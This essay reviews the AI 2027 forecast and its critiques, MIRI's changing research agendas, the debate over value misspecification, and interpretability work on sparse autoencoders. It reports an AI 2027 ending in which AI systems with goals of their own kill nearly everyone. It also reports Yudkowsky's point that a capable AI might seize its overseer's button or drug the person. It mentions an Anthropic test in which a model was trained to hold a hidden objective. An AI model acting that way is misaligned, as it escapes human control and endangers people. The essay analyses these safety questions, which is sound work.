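Daniel Kokotajlo, who got a median date of about 2030 from Cotra's spreadsheet, later led work on a much more detailed forecast. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In early 2027 its AI systems come close to automating all coding. Within about a year they improve one another until they far surpass the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff find signs that the systems have goals of their own, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company keeps racing, and the AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other the company slows down for a few months and ends up with systems that seem safe, though nobody there can be sure.

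Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within a few weeks, and some made life decisions because of it. Critics then found serious faults in the model used to produce its forecast date.

### What the team claimed about 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues called AI 2027 their best guess but also one of many possible futures, and said they were aiming for accuracy, not recommending anything. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *50* (2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as a story that detailed could be. On the largest questions, such as whether AI systems would develop goals their makers did not intend, they wrote what they thought most likely, but they knew that many smaller details were unlikely. For example, they had to pick particular goals for the AI systems, and Lifland recalls giving the ones they picked a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

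A story made up only of the most likely events can also be unrealistic. Lifland imagines a very strange kind of event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome for the month will never include such an event, yet the chance of at least one in three years is about 67%. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more surprises.

The team treated 2027 as the most likely single year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks), but their median dates were later. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and less in each year after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 is 49%, so the median falls in 2030. Kokotajlo's own median was 2027 when drafting began and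 2028 at publication, while Lifland's was 2031.

Several newspapers later reported that the team had postponed its prediction, because they compared its old most likely year with its new median. The year in the title *AI 2027* probably added to the confusion. The AI Futures Project corrected them in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, but admitted that the team had not made its old medians very prominent.

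### The timelines model

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, which forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is roughly an AI that can do a human researcher's programming 30 times as fast and as cheaply. The model relies mainly on data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, judged by how long they take a person. The model uses the time horizon at which the AI succeeds 80% of the time.

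In the simpler of the model's two versions, the time horizon starts at 15 minutes in 2025 and first doubles in 4.5 months. The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to a constant doubling time, and about the same to one that shrinks by 10% with each doubling. In the shrinking case, n doublings take

Months = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n)

This total stays below 45 months for any n, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months, whatever the starting level. The forecasters also had to decide what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months and Lifland chose 10 years. The table gives both in working time, at about 167 hours a month.

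| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 45.8 | 206 months | 44.6 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, but the shrinking curve reaches it only eight months later. These figures leave out the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which the model adds to both curves. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation starting from 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

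Titotal then fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points almost equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of only a few months. The formula for research speed-ups also implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up progress in algorithms by only 3–30%. A graph that the team had shared widely did not come from the model.

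Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, agreed that the graph was misleading and dropped one of their arguments for the shrinking doubling time. They kept the argument that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. Even if the doubling time didn't shrink, they said, the model gave more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, a longer reply, admits a few mistakes but denies that they make the model bad.

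The critique gives strong reason to distrust the model's dates but weaker reason to rule out early arrival, because the story's date did not come from the model. Lifland told AXRP that the timelines work mostly explained the team's reasoning, and that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken too much rewriting. Still, the model did more than confirm what Lifland and Kokotajlo already believed. Partly because of early versions, Lifland moved his median for AGI earlier, from 2035 to 2032, while Kokotajlo moved his later, from 2027 to 2028.

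Some readers relied more on the team's record than on its equations. In a 2021 scenario covering the years to 2026, Kokotajlo predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping export controls on AI chips. Co-author Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, describes that scenario as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history. That is some evidence of good judgement, but it comes from one scenario and a friendly reviewer.

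### Whether to act on a weak model

Titotal accepted rough models as an exercise but objected to people taking "shoddy toy models" seriously and basing life decisions on them. Titotal recommended plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI, and warned against actions that could backfire badly if the forecast is wrong.

Ma, who works on AI governance, accepted much of the technical criticism but rejected this advice, arguing that a person who ignores the forecast and stays in her job is also relying on a model, usually an unstated one in which staying turns out well. That is true, but it doesn't show that the published model is the better guide. One commenter mentioned Paul Samuelson's predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, and an economics paper that politicians used to justify austerity before critics found a spreadsheet error. In both cases people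 might have done better with no formal model. Common sense is a good guide to the consequences of leaving a job, since many people have done it, but a poor guide to when superhuman AI will arrive.

Ma's second argument is that the costs of error are unequal. Someone who prepares for early AI and turns out to be wrong may lose some savings or damage her career, but someone who fails to prepare could lose much more. Suppose a student is thinking of leaving her degree to work on AI safety. Compared with staying, leaving is worth 10 units if AI arrives early and −2 if it arrives late. She should leave if the chance of early arrival is above

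2 / (2 + 10) ≈ 17%

A crude model might be enough for her decision if it can distinguish a 5% chance from a 30% chance, since she does not need to know whether the chance is 30% or 60%. However, titotal's criticisms could change the estimate from 30% to 5%. The 10 units must also measure what her own work would change, not how bad the disaster would be. If leaving would do only one unit of good when AI arrives early, the threshold rises to 67%.

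Ma thinks most of the life changes people were making are reasonable hedges, including saving less for a few years, delaying children and leaving university for a job at a nonprofit. Delaying children is harder to reverse than the other two. Ma grants that in governance a false alarm might do more harm than a missed alarm, because officials may stop listening to people who have been wrong.

The third argument is that there may be no robust plan for AI governance. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go into state policy or work with the current administration, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend the first ten becoming an expert. A compromise between the two could be poor either way. Suppose each specialised plan does 10 units of good if its timeline is right and 1 if it is wrong, while the compromise always does 4. The plan suited to the likelier timeline then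 has an expected value of at least 5.5, so the compromise is never the best choice. Choosing between the specialised plans requires at least a rough probability for each timeline.

Unlike an individual, a group can follow both specialised plans at once. Two people who each take one do 11 units between them whichever timeline is right, compared with 8 if both compromise. So a field can be robust even if no single career in it is, as long as its members or funders check that people are working on both plans.

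Lifland agreed with titotal that people mostly shouldn't take actions that would go badly wrong under long timelines. He added that nobody can follow this advice without some idea of how likely the different timelines are, and wanted to know what probability titotal gave to AGI by 2030. The student would also need an estimate of that probability to apply the advice.

### The least bad model, or many models

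Lifland and Kokotajlo also defended the model as the "least bad" one available. They said that publishing it showed where their estimates came from and let other people criticise and improve it. Titotal's critique is good evidence that publishing helped in this way, but not that readers should give the model much weight. One commenter proposed instead using a wide ensemble of models, including some in which progress slows or stops, and giving the *AI 2027* model very little weight.

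Titotal had drawn six curves that arguably fit METR's data, without endorsing any of them or treating them as equally likely.

| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time shrinks by 20% each time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The team's shrinking curve, with research speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast trend of 2024–2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
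| Growth accelerates gradually | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | never | never |

Weighted equally, Jurkovic's curves give a 50% chance of reaching the threshold by the end of 2027, and Lifland's give 33%. Lifland's updated models from the same summer gave about a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by then. So an ensemble does not automatically lead to later dates, and the dispute becomes how to weight the curves. The two fastest curves have since proved wrong about the milestone, because in August 2026 the team still expected full coding automation to be about a year or more away. But Todd found that most forecasters in this period erred in the other direction, so a critic can't simply give the slow curves more weight.

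### How the team discounts its own model

The forecasters do not take the model's output as their final view. In April 2025, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, while the model's was December 2028. His date was later because the model might be flawed or incomplete, and because other methods pointed to later dates. In 2026 he thought his later date looked better than the model's, but he planned a smaller adjustment to the newer model's forecast because the team had tested that model more.

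Brendan Halstead made a similar adjustment in the summer of 2026. The milestone was now the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. His version of the model gave this a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures too confident and reduced them to 60% and 80%. Someone could get the same results by giving the model 80% weight and the remaining 20% to a slower alternative:

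By 2030: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

By 2035: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

This makes the adjustment easier to question. A critic who gave the model half the weight would get 45% by 2030 and 65% by 2035.

Doubts about the model can move dates earlier as well as later. In January 2026, Lifland put the automated coder about 1.5 years later than his model did. He put AGI about 1.5 years earlier than the model did, because it left out AI's effect on chip design and the wider economy. He knew which way that omission pushed the result, but his allowance for unknown errors rests much more on judgement.

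### Revisions in both directions

| Date | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The dates moved later during 2025 as progress fell behind the scenario and the team corrected its model, and it released a new model in December. In 2026 the dates moved earlier, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why. After METR measured new AI models, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because one of the new models, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. With a constant four-month doubling time, the shorter required horizon alone brings the date forward by about six months.

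By August the team preferred a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that they were working twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to working 20 times as fast:

Months = 5 × log2((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

This pointed to the spring of 2028. If the current speed were 1.04 times normal, about the lowest he considered plausible, the estimate would be 44 months. Forecasts based on revenue and time horizons gave almost the same date, which made him slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to all three forecasts, and the team acknowledged that wanting to confirm existing views might have influenced its choices.

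The scenario's predictions were specific enough to grade, which gave the team another check. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, or 75% when each prediction was counted separately instead of grouped by category. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, but the best score on a well-known coding test in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model that matched the story's dates, but only 0.66 times the pace shown in the misleading graph.

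By the summer the overall range was 70–90%. The story wrongly predicted that China would merge its leading AI projects by mid-2026. The speedup of AI research by AI was also far behind schedule, partly because the team had lowered its estimate of the starting level. This was a serious miss because that speedup drives the story's rapid progress in 2027.

### The November 2026 update

METR then published evidence that the research speed-up had caught up. After studying Anthropic for 11 weeks, it estimated that the company's internal models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

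Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use this to calculate an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), five months ahead of the scenario. Unless companies deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

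Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. One of their new methods keeps only the simulations that match METR's figure, which gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. But such a surprise is also evidence against the model. If someone had been 80% confident in the model, and METR's result had a 20% chance under a rival explanation, their confidence should fall to about 44%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusions. Most of their simpler extrapolations gave dates between late 2027 and mid-2028.

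Tadepalli (2026) offers a rival explanation in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as a major cause, though it removed the supporting evidence from the public report. It did not rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments. If that grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be about 1.24 times as fast. Anthropic staff reported in informal polls that they worked up to 12 times as fast with AI, but Tadepalli infers a speedup of only about 1.3 times from a survey of OpenAI researchers. That would add roughly another 10% to overall progress. Together, these effects would make progress about 1.4 times as fast, which is below METR's main estimate but inside its wider range. Tadepalli thinks the true contribution of AI is somewhat larger.

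He also points out that METR's evidence covers only AI research. Other kinds of work may need data that is slow to collect. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes the direction of AI from the speed and scale of the change. METR's report supports the claim that AI is starting to accelerate AI research much better than it supports the claim that AI will soon match experts at everything.

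*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Mowshowitz rejects plans that need more time than that and plans that have no fallback if one arrives later. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Their case for slowing down came before the new date, since the AI Futures Project had published proposals for it in July and August, when Kokotajlo still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only about 50%. The timing of a pause depends more on the forecast. Governments could tie a pause to a measured level of AI-driven acceleration instead of a calendar date, but they would first have to settle disputes like Tadepalli's over METR's figures.

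## Alignment research agendas built on contested assumptions

*AI 2027* could be checked against events within months. AI safety researchers usually wait much longer for such a check because the advanced systems they worry about do not exist yet, but they have to assume something about those systems before they can start work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, spent most of a decade on research that followed from one picture of what an advanced AI would be. In 2023, researchers who study the inside of neural networks made a similar bet, and one large team learned the result in about two years.

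### MIRI's picture of an AI

MIRI pictured a future AI as an agent that has an objective and beliefs about the world, and takes whatever action it expects to score best on that objective. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, who led much of MIRI's research, illustrated the danger with the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the room floods.

Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. After enough buckets, the broom assigns a 99.9% probability to the cauldron being full. One more bucket would raise that to 99.99%, and its objective gives no weight to a wet floor, so it keeps pouring. Soares blamed the objective, which left out other things Mickey cared about.

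MIRI's first research agenda, from 2014, covered how to design reliable, error-tolerant agents and how such agents could learn what to value. According to the introduction quoted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, MIRI started early because it believed theoretical work done then would make it easier to design safe systems later.

Much of this theory concerned "embedded agency". A chess program can treat the board as separate from itself, but an AI acting in the world is part of the world it reasons about. It is also smaller than that world and has to reason about itself. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) lists the results MIRI was proudest of, including logical induction (a way to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical claims) and new versions of decision theory.

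### How confident MIRI was

The aim of these results was "deconfusion", which Soares describes as becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, he was confused about infinity at 10, as the best mathematicians of 1700 were. By 20 he was not, because later mathematicians had worked out better concepts and he could learn them. He did not expect the results to show engineers how to build a safe AI.

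In 2017 MIRI added a more ambitious programme to look for new foundations for AI. These would replace gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their internal numbers to reduce errors. MIRI thought systems trained this way would be too opaque to make safe. It hired engineers to write software that tested its ideas, and kept most of the work private.

Soares wrote that it was "very possible" to resolve enough confusion before anyone built AGI. Nobody on the team expected the new research to fail soon, and some hoped it would lead to ways of working on every basic alignment problem. But he also called it "blue sky" research and admitted that the evidence of progress was mostly abstract argument, with little to demonstrate. An outside funder in 2018 therefore had to rely on MIRI's judgement of its own work.

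MIRI also published forecasts of its progress that funders could check. For 2016, it expected significant progress on value learning and error tolerance, and little on Vingean reflection (how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself). The opposite happened. When MIRI later merged most of the three topics into one category, the errors cancelled out and the forecast looked more accurate than it had been. MIRI's *2018 Research Plans and Predictions* (2018) points this out and counts the episode as "multiple prediction failures". The admission is unusually candid, and the failures suggest that MIRI could not tell in advance which parts of its agenda would yield results.

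### The programme that failed

By the end of 2020 Soares had concluded that the 2017 programme had "largely failed", according to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Many staff, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory.

It is hard to learn much from a failure with so many possible causes. Suppose a funder had given the theory a 50% chance of being sound, and thought that the project would fail for certain if it was unsound and had an 80% chance of failing even if it was sound. After the failure, her credence in the theory should be

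0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%

If she had expected a sound theory to fail only 30% of the time, her credence should drop to 23%. A funder can ask for that expected failure rate before the work starts. MIRI had kept the details private, so outsiders had little chance of working out what had gone wrong.

MIRI had a reason to stop whether or not the theory was wrong. It believed the field had a deadline, so research that would take 30 years would be no use if AGI was 15 years away. It considered housing a wider range of approaches instead, though its leaders remained just as pessimistic about most alternatives outside MIRI. Their pessimism was consistent, since all the known approaches could fail, but it meant that the failure did not move MIRI towards other researchers' methods.

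In a comment under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee gives a personal view that the earlier Agent Foundations work was a clear success and that its ideas have become basic to discussions of agency in AI. The employee calls the later research push "absolutely the right bet" but says it produced essentially nothing. The push could have been a good bet even though it failed, but an insider's opinion is weak evidence that it was.

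Some of the theory outlasted the programme. In 2020 MIRI highlighted infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's framework for reasoning under misspecification, where the truth may not be among the hypotheses considered.

### From research to raising the alarm

Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* sets out how often the organisation has changed course.

| Period | MIRI's main effort |
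|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Speeding up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI |
| About 2006–2012 | Building communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning |
| 2013–2016 | Agent Foundations research |
| 2017–2020 | The search for new foundations for AI |
| 2021–2022 | Looking for a better plan |
| From 2023 | Policy and public communication |

The largest change came around 2003. MIRI's founders had assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality, so building a superintelligence seemed urgent. Yudkowsky then decided that the assumption was completely wrong and turned to making AI safe.

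Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, gives two main reasons for the latest change. First, MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. Most of its researchers answered a poll in autumn 2023, and their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. Second, politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan MIRI knew of.

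While MIRI gave up one research plan after another, it became more certain of the core of its worldview. MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended the most advanced AI research. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

A failed search for a solution can reasonably make someone more worried if a successful one would have made them less worried. This applies to MIRI, which in 2018 hoped to solve enough of the alignment problem to make AGI safe. But one team's failure with its own unusual methods is only weak evidence that other people's methods will fail. MIRI bases that conclusion on a separate judgement that most of the field is avoiding the hard parts of the problem.

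Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the new priorities. A footnote to Bourgon's update records a dissenting view that research remained MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that technical evidence aimed at regulators and AI companies would do more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A reader commented that MIRI would probably gain little political influence but would succeed in discouraging people from technical research.

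*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* defends the blunt tone by arguing that only the full message will motivate the drastic measures MIRI wants. It accepts that some people may stop listening in the short term.

Donors stayed with MIRI through the change. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and to continue only a small amount of technical alignment research. Before its first fundraiser in six years, it did not know how many past supporters would fund the new work. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), returning donors provided 62% of what individuals gave. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's main donors, then gave $10 million. These donors seem to have backed MIRI's people or its general view of the danger more than any one research framework.

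### Barnett's argument about human values

MIRI's policy work still relies on the claim that nobody knows how to give an AI the right goals. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that language models have made one part of that problem easier than MIRI predicted.

He is referring to the part that involves writing down what people want. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky imagined asking a wish-granting device to get your mother out of a building. The device throws her out instead of carrying her to safety. To prevent this, the wish would have to include everything else you care about, such as her health. Barnett calls the general task value identification. It requires a function that people can inspect and use, and that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would.

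Barnett thinks GPT-4 came close to providing one, because it usually followed the intention behind an instruction and gave sensible answers to moral questions. He claims that MIRI thought it would be hard both to specify human values and to get an AI to pursue them, and that specifying them has turned out to be easier than MIRI expected. As evidence of MIRI's earlier view, he cites Soares's broom and a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". He does not argue that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand them.

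Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that the difficulty had always been getting the right content into an AI's goals. According to the abstract of the same 2016 paper, a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. Bensinger also asked what anyone gains from an AI that can judge outcomes, since an AI system could already ask a human. Barnett answered that a function inside a computer is much more useful than a person, and complained that Bensinger was still rebutting a claim about understanding that Barnett had not made.

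Yudkowsky objected that nobody can simply connect such a function to an AI. It has to exist physically, perhaps as a person pressing a button, and a capable AI might seize the button or drug the person. Barnett is more optimistic about supervision because checking an answer tends to be easier than producing one, and people can use other AI tools to help.

How far MIRI should change its mind depends on how hard it expected specifying values to be. If MIRI had given specification a 30% chance of success, and getting an AI to pursue the values once specified a 10% chance, it would have put the chance of doing both at 3%. Learning that specification was solved would raise this to 10%. If it had thought specification 95% likely to succeed, the same news would raise the chance only from 9.5% to 10%. Soares has written that most of the problem is aiming a powerful AI at anything at all, which is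 closer to the 95% case. The talk and the paper that Barnett cites suggest that MIRI also expected some difficulty with specification.

Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language so early, and that this changed some of their views. Early language ability could help with shaping an AI's goals as well as with specifying them. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI that understands honesty and helpfulness early in its development is more likely to end up with motives built around those concepts.

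Bensinger thinks training on almost any difficult task will correct an AI's false beliefs, because they make its predictions worse. The same training may not correct its goals, since an AI with the wrong goals can predict just as well. A critic answered that developers also choose the training signal and can penalise bad behaviour as directly as bad predictions. The disagreement is then about whether behaviour that developers reward in training will persist in situations they could not test. GPT-4's good answers to moral questions are weak evidence on this question.

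### The assumption behind sparse autoencoders

MIRI wanted to replace neural networks because they were too opaque. Interpretability researchers try to make the networks less opaque, and from 2023 many focused on sparse autoencoders.

A neural network's activity at any moment is a list of numbers, one for each unit, or neuron. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so looking at neurons one by one explains little. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept its own direction in the space of possible activity.

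Three concepts can share two neurons, for example, if their directions are 120 degrees apart. To read a concept, one measures how far the neurons' activity points in its direction and treats negative readings as zero. If one concept is active at strength 1, the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If two are active at strength 1, their readings are only 0.5 each. The scheme works well only when few concepts are active at once.

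A sparse autoencoder tries to find these directions without being told what the concepts are. It converts the network's activity into a much longer list of "features", most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activity from that list. Training in the standard version minimises

Loss = squared error of the rebuilt activity + λ × total strength of the active features

A larger λ means fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Researchers then work out what each feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most.

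The method assumes that the network works with sparse concepts of this kind, and that the penalty picks out those concepts rather than other convenient ones. The second assumption can fail even if the first is true. Suppose a network has perpendicular directions for "starts with S" and for the word "short", and both are active at strength 1 whenever "short" appears. Two separate features would add 2 to the penalty, while one combined feature would add only √2, or about 1.4. Training therefore favours a "short" feature that covers both, and the "starts with S" feature does not activate on that word. David Chanin and colleagues reported this effect in real language models in 2024 and called it feature absorption.

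### From optimism to DeepMind's tests

Early results from sparse autoencoders were exciting. After testing them on a very small language model in October 2023, Anthropic said the next main obstacle to understanding large models was engineering rather than science. In May 2024 it extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers turned that feature up, the model brought the bridge into almost every conversation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team released more than 400 sparse autoencoders that year for other researchers to use.

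In March 2025 the same team published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, after testing whether the features helped to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The team compared the features with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the network's raw activity and learns the weights from labelled examples.

The probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used about 20 of the autoencoder's features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap. The team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders and suggested the field had invested too much in them. It had found them helpful for spotting faults in datasets, however, and did not call them useless.

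A probe has an advantage when researchers already know what they are looking for and have labelled examples of it. But if the autoencoder's features matched the concepts the network used, they should have been less likely than a probe to depend on accidental patterns in the training data, which should have helped on unfamiliar prompts. The result therefore counts against that assumption as well as the tool, though a poorly trained autoencoder could produce it too.

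Other groups had similar trouble around that time. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues ran tests on 113 datasets and found no consistent gain from adding sparse autoencoders to ordinary probes. In AxBench, a set of tests from researchers at Stanford, prompting a model changed its behaviour more effectively than adjusting its features.

### Pragmatic interpretability and its critics

By December 2025, the DeepMind team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which it published that month, recommended starting from a problem that matters for safety, choosing a task that measures progress on it, and trying the simplest method first. Researchers could still explore out of curiosity, but for a limited time and with a test at the end.

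Defenders of sparse autoencoders think the tests measured the wrong thing. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in June 2025 that the method is poor at acting on known concepts but good at discovering unknown ones, for which nobody could train a probe. An Anthropic exercise from March 2025 gives them some support. The company trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and sparse autoencoders were among their tools. But these teams could also search the training data and question the model, so the exercise does not show how much the autoencoders contributed.

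Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the more ambitious goal of understanding networks in full. He argued that a simple test that works on today's models might fail on a system that behaves differently, while real understanding should carry over. He and his colleagues had been training networks with very few connections, which are easier to interpret but take much more compute to train. His argument is a reasonable case for keeping some researchers on a method that currently performs worse than simpler ones, much as a community can gain when a few people pursue a theory they doubt.

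DeepMind's response to the tests was fairly moderate. Although it no longer expected sparse autoencoders to transform the field, it released a new set for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025, which kept them available to anyone who disagreed. The team could also change direction much sooner than MIRI because it could compare its method with an alternative that needed little compute, on a task with known answers.

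### Plans that state their assumptions

An organisation can correct its plan more easily if it writes down the assumptions the plan depends on. Anthropic wrote down its assumptions in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), which considers three kinds of scenario.

Anthropic planned its research around optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard it is to make AI safe. In the optimistic ones, existing methods of training AI to behave well are already nearly enough. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort could prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can make very powerful AI safe, and Anthropic says its job would then be to provide evidence of this and help stop people from building it. It planned a portfolio of research, including interpretability and tests for dangerous behaviour, that would be useful across several of the scenarios.

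The document gives neither probabilities nor budget shares, so readers cannot tell how much Anthropic would do differently if it became more pessimistic. It also warns that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until AI becomes very powerful. An AI company has a strong commercial reason to read ambiguous evidence as good news, so it would help if Anthropic said in advance which results it would count as bad.

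Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) presents a single plan and lists five assumptions behind it. The right-hand column of the table gives one consequence of each assumption being wrong.

| What DeepMind assumes | If the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|
| AI developers will continue with roughly the current methods | Safety techniques for today's networks may not transfer |
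| AI abilities will not stop at the human level | Some of the work on overseeing superhuman systems is unnecessary |
| Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, and it could be soon | Slower and more basic research deserves more money |
| AI may speed up AI research | Developers have more time to respond than the plan allows |
| Abilities will not jump suddenly without a large increase in computing power or research effort | Tests on weaker systems may give no warning |

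DeepMind's assumptions that current methods will continue and that AI won't improve in sudden jumps matter most, because it plans to learn from each generation of AI before building the next. MIRI's 2017 programme assumed nearly the opposite, that people would have to replace current methods before they could make AI safe. A funder who finds both views plausible can use DeepMind's list of assumptions to see which of its projects would lose their value if MIRI were right. Work on interpreting neural networks would lose much of its value, but better security around AI systems might keep most of it.

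### Why failed agendas are a biased sample

MIRI's search for new foundations and DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders are well known partly because they disappointed the people who led them, so we can't use them to estimate how often commitment to one framework fails. Suppose 40 research groups commit to a single framework, 40 others spread their effort, and a quarter of each fail. A historian who looks only for committed groups that failed will find ten examples and may conclude that commitment is dangerous, even though the other groups failed just as often.

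The sample also over-represents research groups that are candid about failure. MIRI and DeepMind both published frank accounts of what went wrong, but many agendas probably end without any published account.

Commitment to a contested idea has also succeeded in AI. Around 2020, many researchers doubted that simply training larger networks on more data would keep producing large gains. OpenAI invested heavily in the idea and became one of the leading AI companies as a result. Commitment would look wise to someone who studied only that decision.

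A fairer study would list every alignment agenda that received funding in a particular year, such as 2018, and define failure before looking at the results. It should also record how firmly each group was committed at the time, since people tend to remember their doubts differently once they know the outcome. Even then, the sample would be small. If five of 20 committed agendas failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%.
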